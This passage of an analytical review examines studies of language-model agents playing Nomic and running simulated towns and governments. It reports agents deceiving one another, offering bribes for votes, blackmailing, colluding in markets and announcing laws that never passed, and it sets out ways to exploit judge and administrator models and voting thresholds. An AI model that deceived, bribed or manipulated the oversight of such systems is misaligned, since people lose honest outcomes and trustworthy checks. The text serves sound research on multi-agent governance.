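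In another thesis kept on the Agora Wiki, Steve (1997) examined whether rules change only when players adopt a proposal, or can also change through the effect of other rules. Steve found that Suber's definition of a rule change does not answer the question. The starting rules contain at least one change of the second kind, since the voting threshold drops from unanimity to simple majority without a vote. If such changes are allowed in general, a player needs to win only one vote, for a rule that will later rewrite others without further votes. Several Nomic games had adopted the same answer to Steve's question, but Steve argued that they had not reached it independently, and that perhaps nobody had examined the text closely before.

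Agora has also replaced Suber's two tiers with a finer scale, giving each rule a power between 0.1 and 4.0. The rules on modification treat a rule's power as a substantive part of it, like its text. This can guard against a majority that tries to promote its own rule, if raising a rule's power takes more than an ordinary vote.

### Large models that vote no

In May 2026 Peter Romero published *Scale-Dependent Collective Adaptation in Self-Amending LLM Societies*, which compared language models of several sizes from two families as they played Nomic. According to PulseAugur's *LLM societies show mid-scale optimum for collective adaptation*, a machine-written summary, mid-sized models adopted rules most effectively and also produced diverse amendments and a balanced consensus. Small models rarely tried to change the rules. Large models tended to vote restrictively or end in gridlock, especially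 in groups that mixed model sizes.

The small models' inactivity looks like a failure to use the procedure. The large models' votes are harder to interpret. Under Suber's original scoring, a player loses 10 points when its proposal is voted down, and while unanimity is required, a single opposing vote is enough to defeat it. A model that blocked every proposal could therefore be playing well, but it could also be cautious about any change or unable to recognise a proposal that would benefit it. A researcher could test the first explanation by removing the penalty and running the game again. If the large models then approved more proposals, they had probably been voting to hurt their rivals.

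A bargaining experiment makes the distinction easier to measure. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026), three copies of a model each represent a different constituency, with instructions to get it the highest payoff. One representative makes a final offer and all three vote on it, under either majority rule or unanimity. If the offer fails, everyone gets a fallback payoff.

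Suppose each constituency gets 4 under the fallback. An offer of 6, 6 and 3 leaves the third constituency worse off, so under unanimity its representative has good reason to veto it. An offer of 5 each benefits everyone, so any representative who votes no goes against their instructions. In one condition, the proposer also sees how many constituencies would gain from a plan. Comparing this with the condition without this count can help show whether proposers miss good agreements because they fail to work out who would benefit.

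The same method would be harder to apply to Nomic, where the value of a rule depends on later rules. A player might reasonably reject a proposal that gives it points now if the proposal would also help a rival change the voting rules next turn.

### NomicLaw

In a simpler game, agents write laws that never take effect. In *NomicLaw*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) gave language models four legal dilemmas about AI, including a self-driving car collision and a symphony composed by an AI. In each of five rounds, every agent proposed a rule, argued for it and voted for one proposal, which could be its own. The agent whose proposal won got 10 points. If the vote was tied or undecided, agents got 5 points each. The agents could see all earlier proposals, arguments, votes and scores.

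Hota and Jokinen tested ten open models, first in groups of five copies of the same model and then in a mixed group of all ten. Agents voted for themselves much less in the mixed group, where the rate ranged from 3% of rounds for Gemma3 to 44% for Llama3. In the groups of identical copies, Llama2 voted for itself 87% of the time and Qwen3 74%.

An agent can exploit the scoring by voting for itself. If five agents all vote for themselves, the vote is tied and each gets 5 points, so after five rounds each has 25. If they instead take turns winning, each has 10. The scoring therefore rewards a group for never agreeing on a law. The Llama2 copies came close to this outcome. Each won an average of 6% of rounds, which implies that about 70% of rounds had no winner.

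This shows a weakness in the scoring, but not that Llama2 tried to exploit it. An agent would also naturally vote for itself if it wanted its own proposal to win or preferred text it had just written. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could stop awarding points for ties. An agent that had been aiming for ties would then have a reason to coordinate on a winner.

Hota and Jokinen also report that the agents formed alliances and betrayed trust. Their measures of this are sensitive to group size, as a comparison with random voting shows:

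| | Ten different models | Five copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Returned a vote to a supporter from the previous round | 16% | 45% |
| The same, if votes were random | 10% | 20% |
| Changed their vote from one round to the next | 72% | 43% |
| The same, if votes were random | 90% | 80% |
| Moved into or out of the winning bloc between rounds | 39% | 36% |

Identical copies returned each other's votes more often than chance would predict, and by a wider margin than the mixed group, whose rate was only a little above chance. The share of possible voting links that agents used was 0.25 among copies and 0.11 in the mixed group. Hota and Jokinen interpret this as denser endorsement among copies, but the difference follows from the size of the groups. Five agents with one vote each can use 5 of 20 possible links, and ten agents can use 10 of 90.

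The evidence of betrayal is weaker still. Hota and Jokinen identified blocs by who voted for the winning proposal, and the agents wrote new proposals every round, so an agent that changed blocs may just have preferred a different proposal. Evidence of betrayal would have to show that the agent broke an agreement.

In the mixed group, DeepSeek-R1 won 21 of 120 rounds and Llama2 won 16, while Llama3 and Gemma3 won one each. Self-voting does not explain the difference, since Llama3 voted for itself the most and Gemma3 the least. DeepSeek-R1's proposals may have been more persuasive, or closer to what the other models would have written, and winning in either way would not be an exploit.

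NomicLaw also leaves out the part of Nomic that matters most for capture. The winning law does not change how the next round works, so no agent can use one win to make the next one easier.

### A league with a judge model

In Softmax's *Nomic Fable*, the rules do take effect. Softmax, an AI company, runs a league in which people submit policies, AI programs that choose a player's moves. Three policies play at a time, and they take turns proposing rule changes, which they debate and decide by majority vote. A language model acting as judge enacts the proposals that pass. Each turn, it also carries out the whole rulebook and updates a record of what the players hold individually and in common.

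Under the starting rules, much of a player's score comes from luck. Each turn, a randomly chosen player gains points equal to the roll of a twelve-sided die, and a proposal that passes earns a bonus from the roll of a six-sided die. A player wins by reaching 40 points, a target that players can amend, or by having the most points when the game ends. League games last 10 to 15 turns, but players do not know the exact number, which makes it harder to save a self-serving proposal for the last turn, when nobody could respond.

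With three players, any two can control the rules. The random award is worth an average of 6.5 points a turn, or about 2.2 per player. Two players can vote to split it and get 3.25 each. The excluded player can then offer one of them 4.5 points and keep 2, which leaves both better off than before. The player now left out can make a counter-offer, and so on. This is another majority cycle, and the player who makes the last successful offer benefits most. Softmax calls the question of what to do about this lottery the game's "founding political question", so a bloc that redirects the award is playing the game as intended.

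Players have apparently changed the scoring in one game, which Softmax lists as won by a policy called daveey with 89. If 89 is the final score, the starting rules cannot explain it. Under those rules, a player with 39 points could gain at most 18 from the two dice in a turn, and so would win with no more than 57. Either the players changed the target or how they earned points, or the judge model made a mistake. A rule change would show that these agents can use the procedure to alter what it takes to win, but not that they got the change through by deceiving the other players or manipulating the vote.

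The judge model creates a further weakness. Suber warned that a program written to help run Nomic can easily be given decisions that belong to the players, even when it only adds up scores. A programmer who chooses between two readings of a rule takes over the role of the Judge, and Softmax's judge model has to make such choices every turn. A policy could therefore propose a rule that the other players read one way and the judge is likely to read another. In Suber's game, the players other than the Judge could overrule a bad reading by unanimous vote. A league that relies on a model needs a similar appeal, or the policy that best predicts the judge will have an advantage over the one that wins the most votes.

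People submit the policies, so a person may have written such a trick into a policy's instructions. If so, the trick's success would be evidence that the model can carry it out, but not that the model tends to try such tricks unprompted.

So far, language models playing these games have mostly failed to use the rule-changing procedure or used it in the ordinary way, and none has clearly exploited it. Romero's small models rarely changed the rules, and the large ones often prevented change. The closest thing to an exploit is the self-voting of the Llama2 copies, which fits the incentives but has simpler explanations. Nomic's rules still have weaknesses, and a model that can follow the arithmetic of a 3-to-2 vote could find several of them by reading the rulebook.

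## Emergence World, a simulated town that votes on its own constitution

In *Emergence World*, a simulated town that the company Emergence AI described in May 2026, an agent can lose its money or its existence in a vote, whereas players of Nomic risk only their scores.

The researchers ran five versions of the town for 15 days each. In four of these worlds, a single model controlled all ten agents: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini. In the fifth, mixed world, Grok and Gemini controlled three agents each, and Claude and GPT-5-mini two each. All five worlds had the same characters, roles, rules and starting resources.

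Each agent starts with three credits. It needs credits to recharge its energy, and it dies if its energy reaches zero. Agents earn credits by presenting their achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant. They can also give credits away or steal them. Another need, called Influence, rises when an agent does something that has an impact, such as publishing a good blog post or getting a proposal accepted at the town hall. An agent therefore has a reason to get laws passed regardless of their content.

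### What a vote can change

A passed proposal can amend the constitution, move credits, create, remove or punish agents, add a tool that everyone can use, or change the simulation's settings. The same 70% threshold applies to all of these, including a change to the threshold itself. The town therefore lacks the second, higher threshold that Barberà and Jackson recommend for changes to the rules.

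Loose wording in the constitution's five articles creates other loopholes. Article 1 allows revision through "agent consensus or emergent necessity" but then limits amendments to town hall proposals, so an agent could claim that an emergency justified skipping the vote. Under Article 3, agents that fail to produce results lose their say over the city's resources, but the article does not specify who judges failure. Article 4 lets an agent fork (split into several versions) without specifying whether each version gets a vote. The researchers do not report any agent exploiting these weaknesses.

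The administrator is a language model that reviews proposals, tracks their progress and carries out the ones that pass. It never acts on its own initiative. Residents can't see it or lobby it in person, but it reads everything they submit, so a proposal could contain text written more to sway the administrator than the voters. The town's published procedure includes no appeal against the administrator's decisions, whereas Nomic's rules include one against the Judge's.

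The procedure for adding tools has a clearer weakness, because agents can approve a tool before anyone has written its code. The proposer then supplies the code, another model reviews it for bugs and security flaws, and the administrator makes a final check for errors. As *Emergence World* describes them, neither check compares the finished tool with what the voters approved. A proposer could win approval for a harmless tool and deliver a different one that runs without errors. Agents added only two tools across all five worlds, and the researchers report no such switch.

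### Seventy per cent of the living

Article 1 requires at least 70% of all agents to vote for a proposal, and it counts the proposer as a yes. With ten agents, a proposal passes as soon as six others vote for it, and it fails once four vote against it, because it can then no longer reach seven votes.

The main text of *Emergence World* describes the voters differently, as "the eligible present population". "Present" could mean alive or in the town hall. All these readings give the same result while ten agents are alive and in the town hall, but they give different results once agents die.

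| Agents alive | Yes votes needed, as 70% of the original ten | Yes votes needed, as 70% of the living | No votes that block, among the living |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| 8 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| 7 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 7, impossible | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 7, impossible | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 7, impossible | 3 | 1 |

If the vote threshold is a share of the original ten agents, each death has the same effect as a permanent no vote. After the fourth death, too few agents remain to amend the constitution or approve the creation of new agents.

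If the share of votes needed to pass a proposal is calculated from the living agents, a bloc gains when its opponents die, just as it would if they were removed from the list of members. Theft could therefore help a bloc win a vote, since a single theft takes all of the victim's credits, up to ten, and could hasten the victim's death.

The town-hall reading would be the easiest to exploit. Three agents that met while the others were asleep or elsewhere could pass a law for all ten. An agent alone in the hall would reach 100% support with its own implied vote. The constitution sets no separate quorum to prevent this.

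The published excerpts suggest that the base was most likely the number of living agents. In the Claude world, three proposals from the first day each passed after six votes besides the proposer's. If only agents in the hall counted, the proposals would have needed that many votes only if at least nine of the ten agents were there. In the mixed world, proposals passed when apparently only three agents were alive, which would be impossible with a base of ten. The full voting records would show which base the town used. The paper lists them among its released materials, but in mid-June 2026 the *Emergence World* repository still described the complete tool-call data as "coming soon".

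When the voting threshold is a share of the living agents, a shrinking bloc could expel most of the town. Seven agents could remove the other three one at a time. Five of those seven could then remove two more, four of the remaining five could remove another, and three of the remaining four could remove one more. The process stops at three agents because two of three votes is only 67%, which falls short of the required supermajority. The supermajority rule protects one more agent than a simple majority would.

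### Five worlds, one voting rule

The worlds had the same constitution but used it very differently. The table combines figures from the paper and the company's web page on *Emergence World*. Crimes are successful punches, thefts and arson attacks.

| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | New constitutional articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 32 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 15 |
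| Grok | 0, after about four days | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within seven days | 2 | 0 |

The Claude agents passed twelve measures on the first day. One taxed inactive agents, another required public research claims to be testable, and a third created reputation scores. Over the 15-day run, the agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favour, which implies between five and eight against. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026), an article in Fortune, describes all 332 as votes in favour, but that number is the total.

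The GPT-5-mini agents submitted proposals but never voted on them, and they died because they neglected their own survival. The Grok agents made only a few proposals before they died. The paper describes approval as high in the Grok world and close to 55% in the mixed world. The researchers describe approval below 55% as gridlock. The web page puts both worlds, along with Gemini's, between 55% and 85%, which the researchers consider healthy. In both accounts, the mixed world had the most disagreement.

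These differences are too uncertain to rank the models. The researchers ran each world several times and found the same broad pattern, but the numbers varied between runs, and the published ones come from one representative run per world. They also chose cheap models because a 15-day run with ten agents and more than 120 tools is expensive. The Grok version did no extended reasoning before it acted. *Emergence World* announced a second season with Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2 Reasoning and GPT 5.4. Stronger models might read proposals more carefully, but they might also find more ways to exploit them.

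Mixing models also changed behaviour. The agent Kade, which Claude controlled, committed no crimes in the all-Claude world. In the mixed world, after Flora burned down Kade's home, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. So a vote among copies of one model is a poor guide to how that model will vote alongside other models.

### Agreement or absent scrutiny

The researchers call approval above 85% a rubber stamp, but near-unanimity could also mean the agents agreed. Ten copies of one model may support the same laws, and a proposer may settle the others' objections by discussing a draft with them before the vote.

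Because a proposal passes on its sixth additional yes vote, as many as three agents can oppose it without getting the chance to vote. This can only partly explain why 98% of recorded votes were in favour. If exactly one of the nine potential voters objected to every bill, and the agents voted in random order, the objector would vote before the sixth yes two times out of three, and about 90% of the recorded votes would be in favour. For the figure to reach 98%, there could be only about one objector for every five bills, unless objectors usually voted late or stayed away.

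Objectors had a reason not to vote. When the threshold is a share of all agents, abstaining hurts a proposal as much as voting no, and it avoids an open quarrel. Some proposals do seem to have failed through abstention. If the 332 votes exclude the proposers' implied ones, at most 54 of the 58 proposals could have received the six yes votes they needed, so at least four did not pass. Opponents could have voted down at most two of these, because there were no more than eight votes against in total. The others may have failed because too few agents voted, been rejected by the administrator as duplicates, or still been open when the run ended.

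The agents' instructions should have produced more open dissent. The constitution made silence a breach of civic duty. Every agent's prompt also included instructions to weigh how a proposal would affect it and the community, and not to vote for everything. Anchor, the conflict mediator, had orders to challenge the others whenever they agreed too easily. But the agents also had an incentive not to dissent. Each gained influence when its own proposals passed, so agents that approved each other's bills would all benefit without having to make a deal.

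*Emergence World* treats the large number of votes as a sign of active engagement. That is weak evidence of scrutiny, because voting was a duty and took a single tool call. The town has separate tools for reading a proposal and voting on it, so researchers could check the logs for how often agents opened a proposal before approving it. They could also insert a few bills that would harm most of the voters. Rehm's replayed votes suggest that language-model voters can react to a bill's contents, so if the Claude agents approved harmful bills as readily as useful ones, that would be strong evidence that they were not checking.

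Until someone runs such a test, the 98% approval rate suggests only a possible weakness. A body that approves nearly everything may also approve a hidden clause, but the researchers report no harmful bill that passed this way.

The Claude agents' world had no crime, but it had the most confirmed deception of the five worlds. In 18 messages, agents told others they had no credits and needed help when the ledger showed they still had some. Most of these messages were repeats, because the judge model counted one claim sent to five agents as five cases.

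Another 11 messages came from declared experiments in which agents spread false claims to see how the population would respond. The original rules prohibited deception, but the town had since adopted articles on falsifiability that rewarded this kind of test. The researchers left these messages out of the count because they thought whether a sanctioned experiment is a violation depends on the definition. An auditor of any self-governing body would face the same problem, since its members can vote to approve what the designers prohibited.

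### Offers to buy votes

Credits can keep an agent alive, so an agent might trade its vote for them. To look for such deals, the researchers used a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to screen all 70,489 logged actions for signs of deception and other violations. They then checked for vote-buying, bribery and misinformation using the records of credits, proposals and votes.

Agents in the Grok world made about 25 explicit offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes, which the study defines as payments for harming or pressuring a third agent. Claude's agents in the mixed world also offered credits for votes. The judge model flagged four of their messages as deception, but all four were open offers. No comparable offers stand out in the account of the Claude world, where a proposer could expect almost every vote without paying.

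Hardly any of the offers led to a deal. No agent completed a bribe in any world, because the payment never arrived, the target voted the other way, or the recipient returned the money. The researchers confirmed two vote trades. In the Grok world, Flora and Genome each cast the vote they had promised the other, without exchanging any credits. In the mixed world, an agent paid a bounty for a vote, but the recipient publicly rejected the deal and returned the credits.

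The study defines a bought vote as an explicit offer, a matching transfer of credits and a vote for the buyer's own proposal. Neither case fully meets this definition, because the Grok agents paid nothing and the recipient in the mixed world returned the credits. The Grok trade was the only one that worked for both sides, and it violated Article 2, which requires agents to vote using independent judgment, so it is a completed exploit in a limited sense. The researchers do not report that it decided a proposal, and the Grok world never added an article to its constitution.

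A lack of enforcement may help explain the failures. Whichever side acts first, the buyer by paying or the voter by voting, has to trust the other to follow through. Grok's agents were also robbing and punching each other from the first day, which gave them little reason to trust one another. A program that held the payment until the vote appeared in the record would remove the need for trust. The low number of completed deals may therefore reflect this town's tools more than the agents' scruples.

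The offers are also weak evidence that the models would try to buy votes unprompted. Flora, the resource strategist, had the instruction "Lobby agents face-to-face before votes" in its prompt, along with instructions to use its resources to build loyalty or destabilise rivals. Anchor's prompt included a recommendation to use credits as leverage. Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, had orders to turn information into leverage and take what it could. An agent that offered credits for a vote may just have been following these instructions. All five worlds used the same prompts, so the prompts alone can't explain differences between the models, but they may explain why agents made offers at all. To test this, the researchers could remove those lines and run the Grok world again.

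The audit probably missed some cases. The judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, received at most 300 characters of detail for each action, and technical faults marked four whole batches of 50 actions as clean in each of the Claude and Grok worlds. The judge also came from the same model family as the agents that ran on Gemini 3 Flash.

False alarms were common too. The researchers checked the 28 messages flagged as deception in the mixed world against the records. They confirmed 12, rejected 7 and could not verify 9. The judge had even flagged agents that truthfully reported a theft.

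The audit looked for lies and illicit payments, but did not test whether agents hid clauses in long bills, combined unpopular measures with popular ones or timed their proposals for when opponents were away. The researchers also defined a category for political blackmail, such as threatening an agent to get its vote, but have not yet measured it systematically. The small number of confirmed trades is therefore weak evidence of how often agents gamed the procedure in other ways.

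### Laws that never passed

Some agents made false claims about the law. In the mixed world, one agent announced that a proposal had passed, although the town had rejected it 37 hours earlier and the agent had voted on it. Flora, also in the mixed world, declared that Article 15 was active, although according to the records the town had rejected it too.

Such a claim can work because many of the town's laws are only text. The software blocks an agent from using a tool in the wrong place, but nothing automatically enforces every article the agents adopt. If the others believe that a rule is in force, they may follow it, and the agent that announced it benefits without winning the vote. Any agent can easily check the claim by opening the constitution or the list of proposals, but the claim can still work if none of them does.

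The researchers classify both statements as violations. Intent to deceive is harder to establish, because an agent that relies on summaries of old events could misremember a result. The researchers don't report anyone obeying either false law, so the statements were at most attempts to deceive.

### The voter who never arrived

Agents in the mixed world tried to add voters. After earlier proposals to recruit new agents failed, one agent proposed creating "Lux v1.07 (Metabolic Auditor)". The town hall marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared on the list of residents, and the logs show no use of the command that creates an agent.

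The survivors spent several days preparing for Lux's arrival. They adopted a welcome protocol, and Kade and Lovely, the two agents that ran on Claude, published a letter to Lux. They wrote that a fourth member would increase the group's "Byzantine fault tolerance", its ability to make sound decisions even if a member fails or lies.

Adding a fourth agent would have removed each existing agent's veto. The 70% threshold requires all three votes when three agents are alive, but three votes are still enough when there are four. The proposal also fixed the newcomer's name and profession. An agent that can write the description of a new voter may be able to create a reliable ally, and no article prevents this.

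There is no sign that anyone planned this, and the new vote never appeared. The problem seems to have been in how the proposal was carried out. The administrator may have marked it as implemented without acting on it, or may have understood it differently from the voters. The mixed world gained a tool called "lux_v107_audit", which the administrator may have treated as fulfilling the proposal, though the study doesn't establish a connection. Elsewhere, the audit counts the claim that Lux existed as misinformation, which seems harsh if the agent that made it was relying on the town hall's status report.

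A mistake like this could distort later votes if the system counted the missing agent. Suppose the roll listed three real agents and two that did not exist. Seventy per cent of five is 3.5, so a proposal would need four votes, and the three real agents could never pass anything. An attacker could also cause this deadlock on purpose by getting approval for agents that would never vote. Counting only agents that have recently acted would prevent the deadlock, but it would let a bloc gain power by keeping its opponents inactive.

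### Mira's vote for its own removal

The best-known vote in the study is among the least documented. According to the company's web page on *Emergence World*, the agent Mira cast the decisive vote for its own removal after the town's governance and the agent's relationships had broken down. In its diary, Mira called this "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". News reports attribute the removal to an "Agent Removal Act".

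Neither the paper nor the company's web page mentions an act by that name. The web page doesn't identify the world where the vote took place, and the paper doesn't mention the vote. The paper's account rules out the published runs of the Gemini and Claude worlds, because all ten agents survived in each, and of the GPT-5-mini world, because its agents never voted. The mixed world fits best because it lost seven agents, Gemini controlled both Mira and Flora there, and it lasted long enough to match the company's description of behaviour that emerged only after long operation. The vote could also have happened in an unpublished run.

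The removal would not have needed a special law, since agents could already remove an agent with an ordinary 70% vote. If Mira's vote was decisive, the others were one vote short of that threshold. The company's statement and the diary entry are evidence that a vote like this took place, but without the proposal and the vote count, nobody outside the company can check who proposed it, how many agents were alive or whether the others had pressured Mira.

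According to the company, this was an authorised use of the procedure. It would have been an exploit if another agent had deceived Mira into voting yes, but the company does not report that. Mira's words are not enough to show that it wanted to die. Its prompt gave it a personality, a diary and a "soul" made of core beliefs, and a language model can write a dramatic exit for a character like that without wanting to die.

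Under the existing rule, when only three agents remain, none can be removed unless it agrees. Barring agents from voting on their own removal would protect them from being talked into supporting it, but it would also take away their votes against it. Among three agents, any two would then hold all the eligible votes and could expel the third. Among two, whichever agent first proposed removing the other would succeed.

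## Experiments that change the institution and keep the agents

The five worlds of Emergence AI's town had the same constitution but different models, so comparing them shows little about the constitution's effect. The opposite design keeps the same models and changes the institution. The position paper *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* argues for such tests because agents that behave well individually can still cause harm together. Most such experiments so far measure ordinary cheating, such as bribery or collusion, and only some include votes that an agent could game.

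### Three structures of government

*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* compares three stylised templates of government in simulations where each agent is a language model playing one institution, such as a treasury or a parliament. The simulations run in Concordia, a framework in which a "game master" model passes messages between agents and decides what their actions lead to. The "communist" template concentrates executive power and has 21 agents. The "socialist" template has 23, including an elected parliament, a constitutional court and an electoral commission. The "federal" template has 28, with separate branches of government and an audit office.

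Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, checked the transcripts, segment by segment, for 14 kinds of corruption. A run counted as a governance failure if at least one segment passed fixed thresholds for severity and confidence. A narrower measure, core corruption, covered eight of these kinds, including bribery, embezzlement and favouritism. The table gives the percentage of runs with a governance failure, followed by the percentage with core corruption.

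| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88 / 75 | 30 / 30 | 75 / 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40 / 10 | 10 / 0 | 80 / 60 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 100 / 70 | 70 / 50 | 90 / 60 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100 / 90 | 100 / 80 | 90 / 70 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100 / 100 | 100 / 80 | 100 / 100 |

The researchers conclude that structure matters more than the choice of model, except for models that fail nearly everywhere. That exception is large, since failure rates under the socialist template ranged from 10% for Claude to 100% for three of the Qwen models, a wider spread than the templates produced within any single model. Each rate is based on only 8 to 12 runs. The difference between Claude's results under the socialist and federal templates is among the clearest, but even there the 95% confidence intervals just touch.

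It is also unclear which part of the structure made the difference, because the templates differ in their economic systems and lists of agencies as well as in how they divide power. The federal template had formal checks and balances, yet Claude failed in eight of ten runs under it. That template also had the most agents, and more agents may produce more text in which a judge can find something wrong. Political labels don't seem to explain the failures, since GPT-5-mini showed the same broad pattern when the researchers removed the labels.

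To check the judge, people rated 200 segments. They agreed with 82% of its flags, and the judge flagged 74% of the segments they considered corrupt. The researchers infer that the corruption rates they report are slightly too low. But a single flagged segment fails a run, and runs averaged about 156 segments if the 180 runs in the main results account for all 28,112. Even rare false alarms could therefore cause an honest run to fail.

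The paper describes three safeguards: a short charter against bribes and collusion, a ban on private messages, and a ban on money transfers. According to the abstract, light safeguards sometimes help, but every row in the table of safeguard comparisons is marked as not run. In the published numbers, only the socialist template was associated with less corruption, and only for some models.

Two of the judge's categories, electoral corruption and state capture (officials shaping rules in return for illicit benefits), come close to gaming a rule-making procedure. The paper doesn't give separate counts for them, and its rates don't distinguish attempts from completed exploits. One passage it gives as an example of a positive case describes companies communicating more often in a way that suggests coordination.

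### Written rules and enforced rules

*Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025) compared a weak charter with a stronger one in a simulated country, where DeepSeek-R1 played legislators, citizens and the media. The characters had traumatic pasts and hidden agendas, and they went through ten sessions that included a budget crisis and a water shortage. Under the weak charter, a majority decided everything. The stronger charter instructed legislators to include the minority, avoid procedural manipulation and put public welfare above their faction's survival. It also required a supermajority for procedural changes and allowed the simulation to veto violations. A third condition added GPT-4o as a mediator in the debates.

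| | Weak charter, free debate | Strong charter, free debate | Strong charter, mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-Preservation Index | 1.85 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Policies enacted | 2 | 6 | 9 |

The Power-Preservation Index measures language, using a program that scans speeches, bills and media reports for self-serving or anti-democratic statements, such as a proposal to ban the minority from a debate, and weights them by severity. An agent that entrenched its own party in polite terms could therefore score well. The strong charter forbade procedural manipulation, so it may have changed how agents described their plans more than the plans themselves.

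Part of the rise in enacted policies comes from the experiment's design, because the weak charter represented filibusters by giving each bill a random chance of failing even when a majority supported it. The published results leave out the combination of a weak charter and a mediator, so the mediator's separate effect is unknown. The configuration file lists one random seed per combination, although the paper reports averages over several. An excerpt that illustrates the strong charter comes from a run named as a weak-charter run.

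In one weak-charter debate, the legislator Chen Chen threatened to release recordings of colleagues taking kickbacks unless they backed its bill. The blackmail failed, as the session ended without a law. The episode is weak evidence of what DeepSeek-R1 would do unprompted, because the researchers had written personas with beliefs such as "Power is the only currency that matters".

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written ban on collusion with an enforced one. In a simulated market, two firms run by AI models repeatedly chose how much of two goods to produce, and could collude by each taking over one good. The researchers paired GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash with themselves and with each other, and ran 90 simulations under each of three regimes. Without rules, 50% of runs ended in severe collusion. Adding a written anti-collusion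 constitution to the prompts produced no reliable improvement. With automatic warnings, fines and suspensions, severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs.

The reasoning behind the sanctions is simple. Punishment deters a profit-seeking firm if

*p* × *S* ≥ Δπ

where *p* is the probability that the institution detects and punishes collusion, *S* is the cost of the punishment, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. If collusion earns an extra 100 and the chance of punishment is one in four, the punishment has to cost at least 400. A deposit like the one Ruan and Zhang require from each agent could give an institution something to take.

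The researchers measured collusion from production figures, so the result doesn't depend on any model's judgment. But the system also looked for signs of market division when deciding whom to punish. Two firms that both cut output of both goods would raise prices without dividing the market, and might escape both the fine and the measurement. This is a weakness, though the researchers don't report firms doing it. The firms also had no say in the rules, whereas colluding members of a body that sets its own fines could vote to lower *S*.

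### Loopholes that open as others close

In Wang, Chen and colleagues' *Law in Silico* (2025), a legislator model revises the law while the agents adapt to it. One company and three labourers interact for four simulated months. DeepSeek-Chat plays all four, as well as the judge and the legislator. The company tries to maximise profit, and the labourers care about pay, hours, safety and savings. The researchers ran each setting six times.

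When the legislator closed one loophole, the company switched to exploitation that the law did not yet cover. Wang and colleagues call this a "cat-and-mouse" dynamic. Labourers' welfare averaged 58.75 without any law and 67.52 with a law that started empty and evolved. This difference is smaller than the standard deviation without a law, so six runs are weak evidence for it. The company also tried eight times to break up strikes by offering bonuses to particular labourers, and in seven of those cases fewer than two labourers kept protesting.

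The company sometimes broke a rule to see whether anyone would enforce it. It once paid 29.5 an hour when the legal minimum was 30, and went back to the minimum after the labourers sued. That underpayment would cost a worker on a 40-hour week 20 a week. In another setting, the researchers charged a fee of 200 to file a lawsuit, as much as that worker would lose in ten weeks. Welfare was lower in that setting, at 69.63 compared with 74.72. The researchers suggest that the fee deterred lawsuits, but labourers filed about as many with it (5.8 per run) as without it (5.5).

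In these cases the company, which was instructed to maximise profit, successfully exploited operating rules. It did not need to game the legislature, but it could have tried. The legislator reviewed the lawsuits that agents filed, especially those that no existing law covered, so whoever filed the most had some control over the legislator's agenda. When the researchers reversed 70% of the rulings and laws that favoured labourers, the company's lawsuits rose from 0.8 to 4.3 per run, while the labourers' fell from 7 to 3.7. The company took advantage of this corruption, which the researchers had introduced.

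### Constitutions from inside and outside

An alternative to both self-government and a separate legislator is to find good rules by automated search and impose them. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared this approach with letting agents write their own constitution. Six agents running on GPT-OSS-120B played three games: gathering resources on a grid, contributing to a shared pool, and trading. In the self-governing condition, the agents started with a blank constitution and could amend it every ten turns. In the other condition, an evolutionary search tried out many constitutions in advance and kept the ones that scored best.

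An amendment passed if it got more yes than no votes. Agents could abstain, and the published procedure has no quorum, so one yes vote and five abstentions could change the constitution. The researchers don't report any agent exploiting this. Agents had little opportunity to exploit absences, since the program asked every agent to vote and a proposer could not wait for opponents to leave.

The pool game had a more promising weakness, because a bloc could have used punishment to remove an opposing voter. Agents could pay one token to take three from someone else, and every ten rounds an overseer eliminated the poorest agent. No bloc tried to make an opponent the poorest this way, as agents spent nothing on punishment in any run of this game.

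The score combined productivity, survival and lack of conflict, and its maximum was about 0.6. Each contribution to the pool was increased by a fixed multiplier and shared equally. The search had optimised its constitution for a multiplier of 1.5.

| Setting | No constitution | Written by the agents | Evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource grid | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Pool, multiplier 1.5 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
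| Pool, multiplier 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

At a multiplier of 0.75, every contribution destroys value. The evolved rules still called for agents to contribute all ten tokens, and went from best to worst. Agents that wrote their own rules could see the new multiplier and did better. In the trading game, neither method helped. The comparison favours evolution somewhat, because the researchers judged it by the same score that the search optimised, and chose each evolved constitution by its average on the same ten random seeds.

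Niranjani and colleagues emphasise that in 30 self-governing runs, no group adopted a rule telling agents to pay to punish each other, whereas the evolved constitution for the pool game had one. The researchers suggest that self-governing groups are reluctant to punish their own members. But only the pool game, which accounted for ten of the 30 runs, had a dedicated punishment action. The punishment rule may not explain the evolved constitution's success, since no agent spent a token on punishment under it. The rule may have worked as a threat, or the instruction to contribute everything may have been enough.

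In 29 of the 30 runs, the agents did adopt penalties, such as cutting the share of a member that contributed too little. The software didn't enforce these penalties, whereas the laws in Rehm's fishery ran as code. An agent could therefore vote for a strict rule and then ignore it without consequence. The researchers don't report how often agents did so.

### Thresholds and the power to propose

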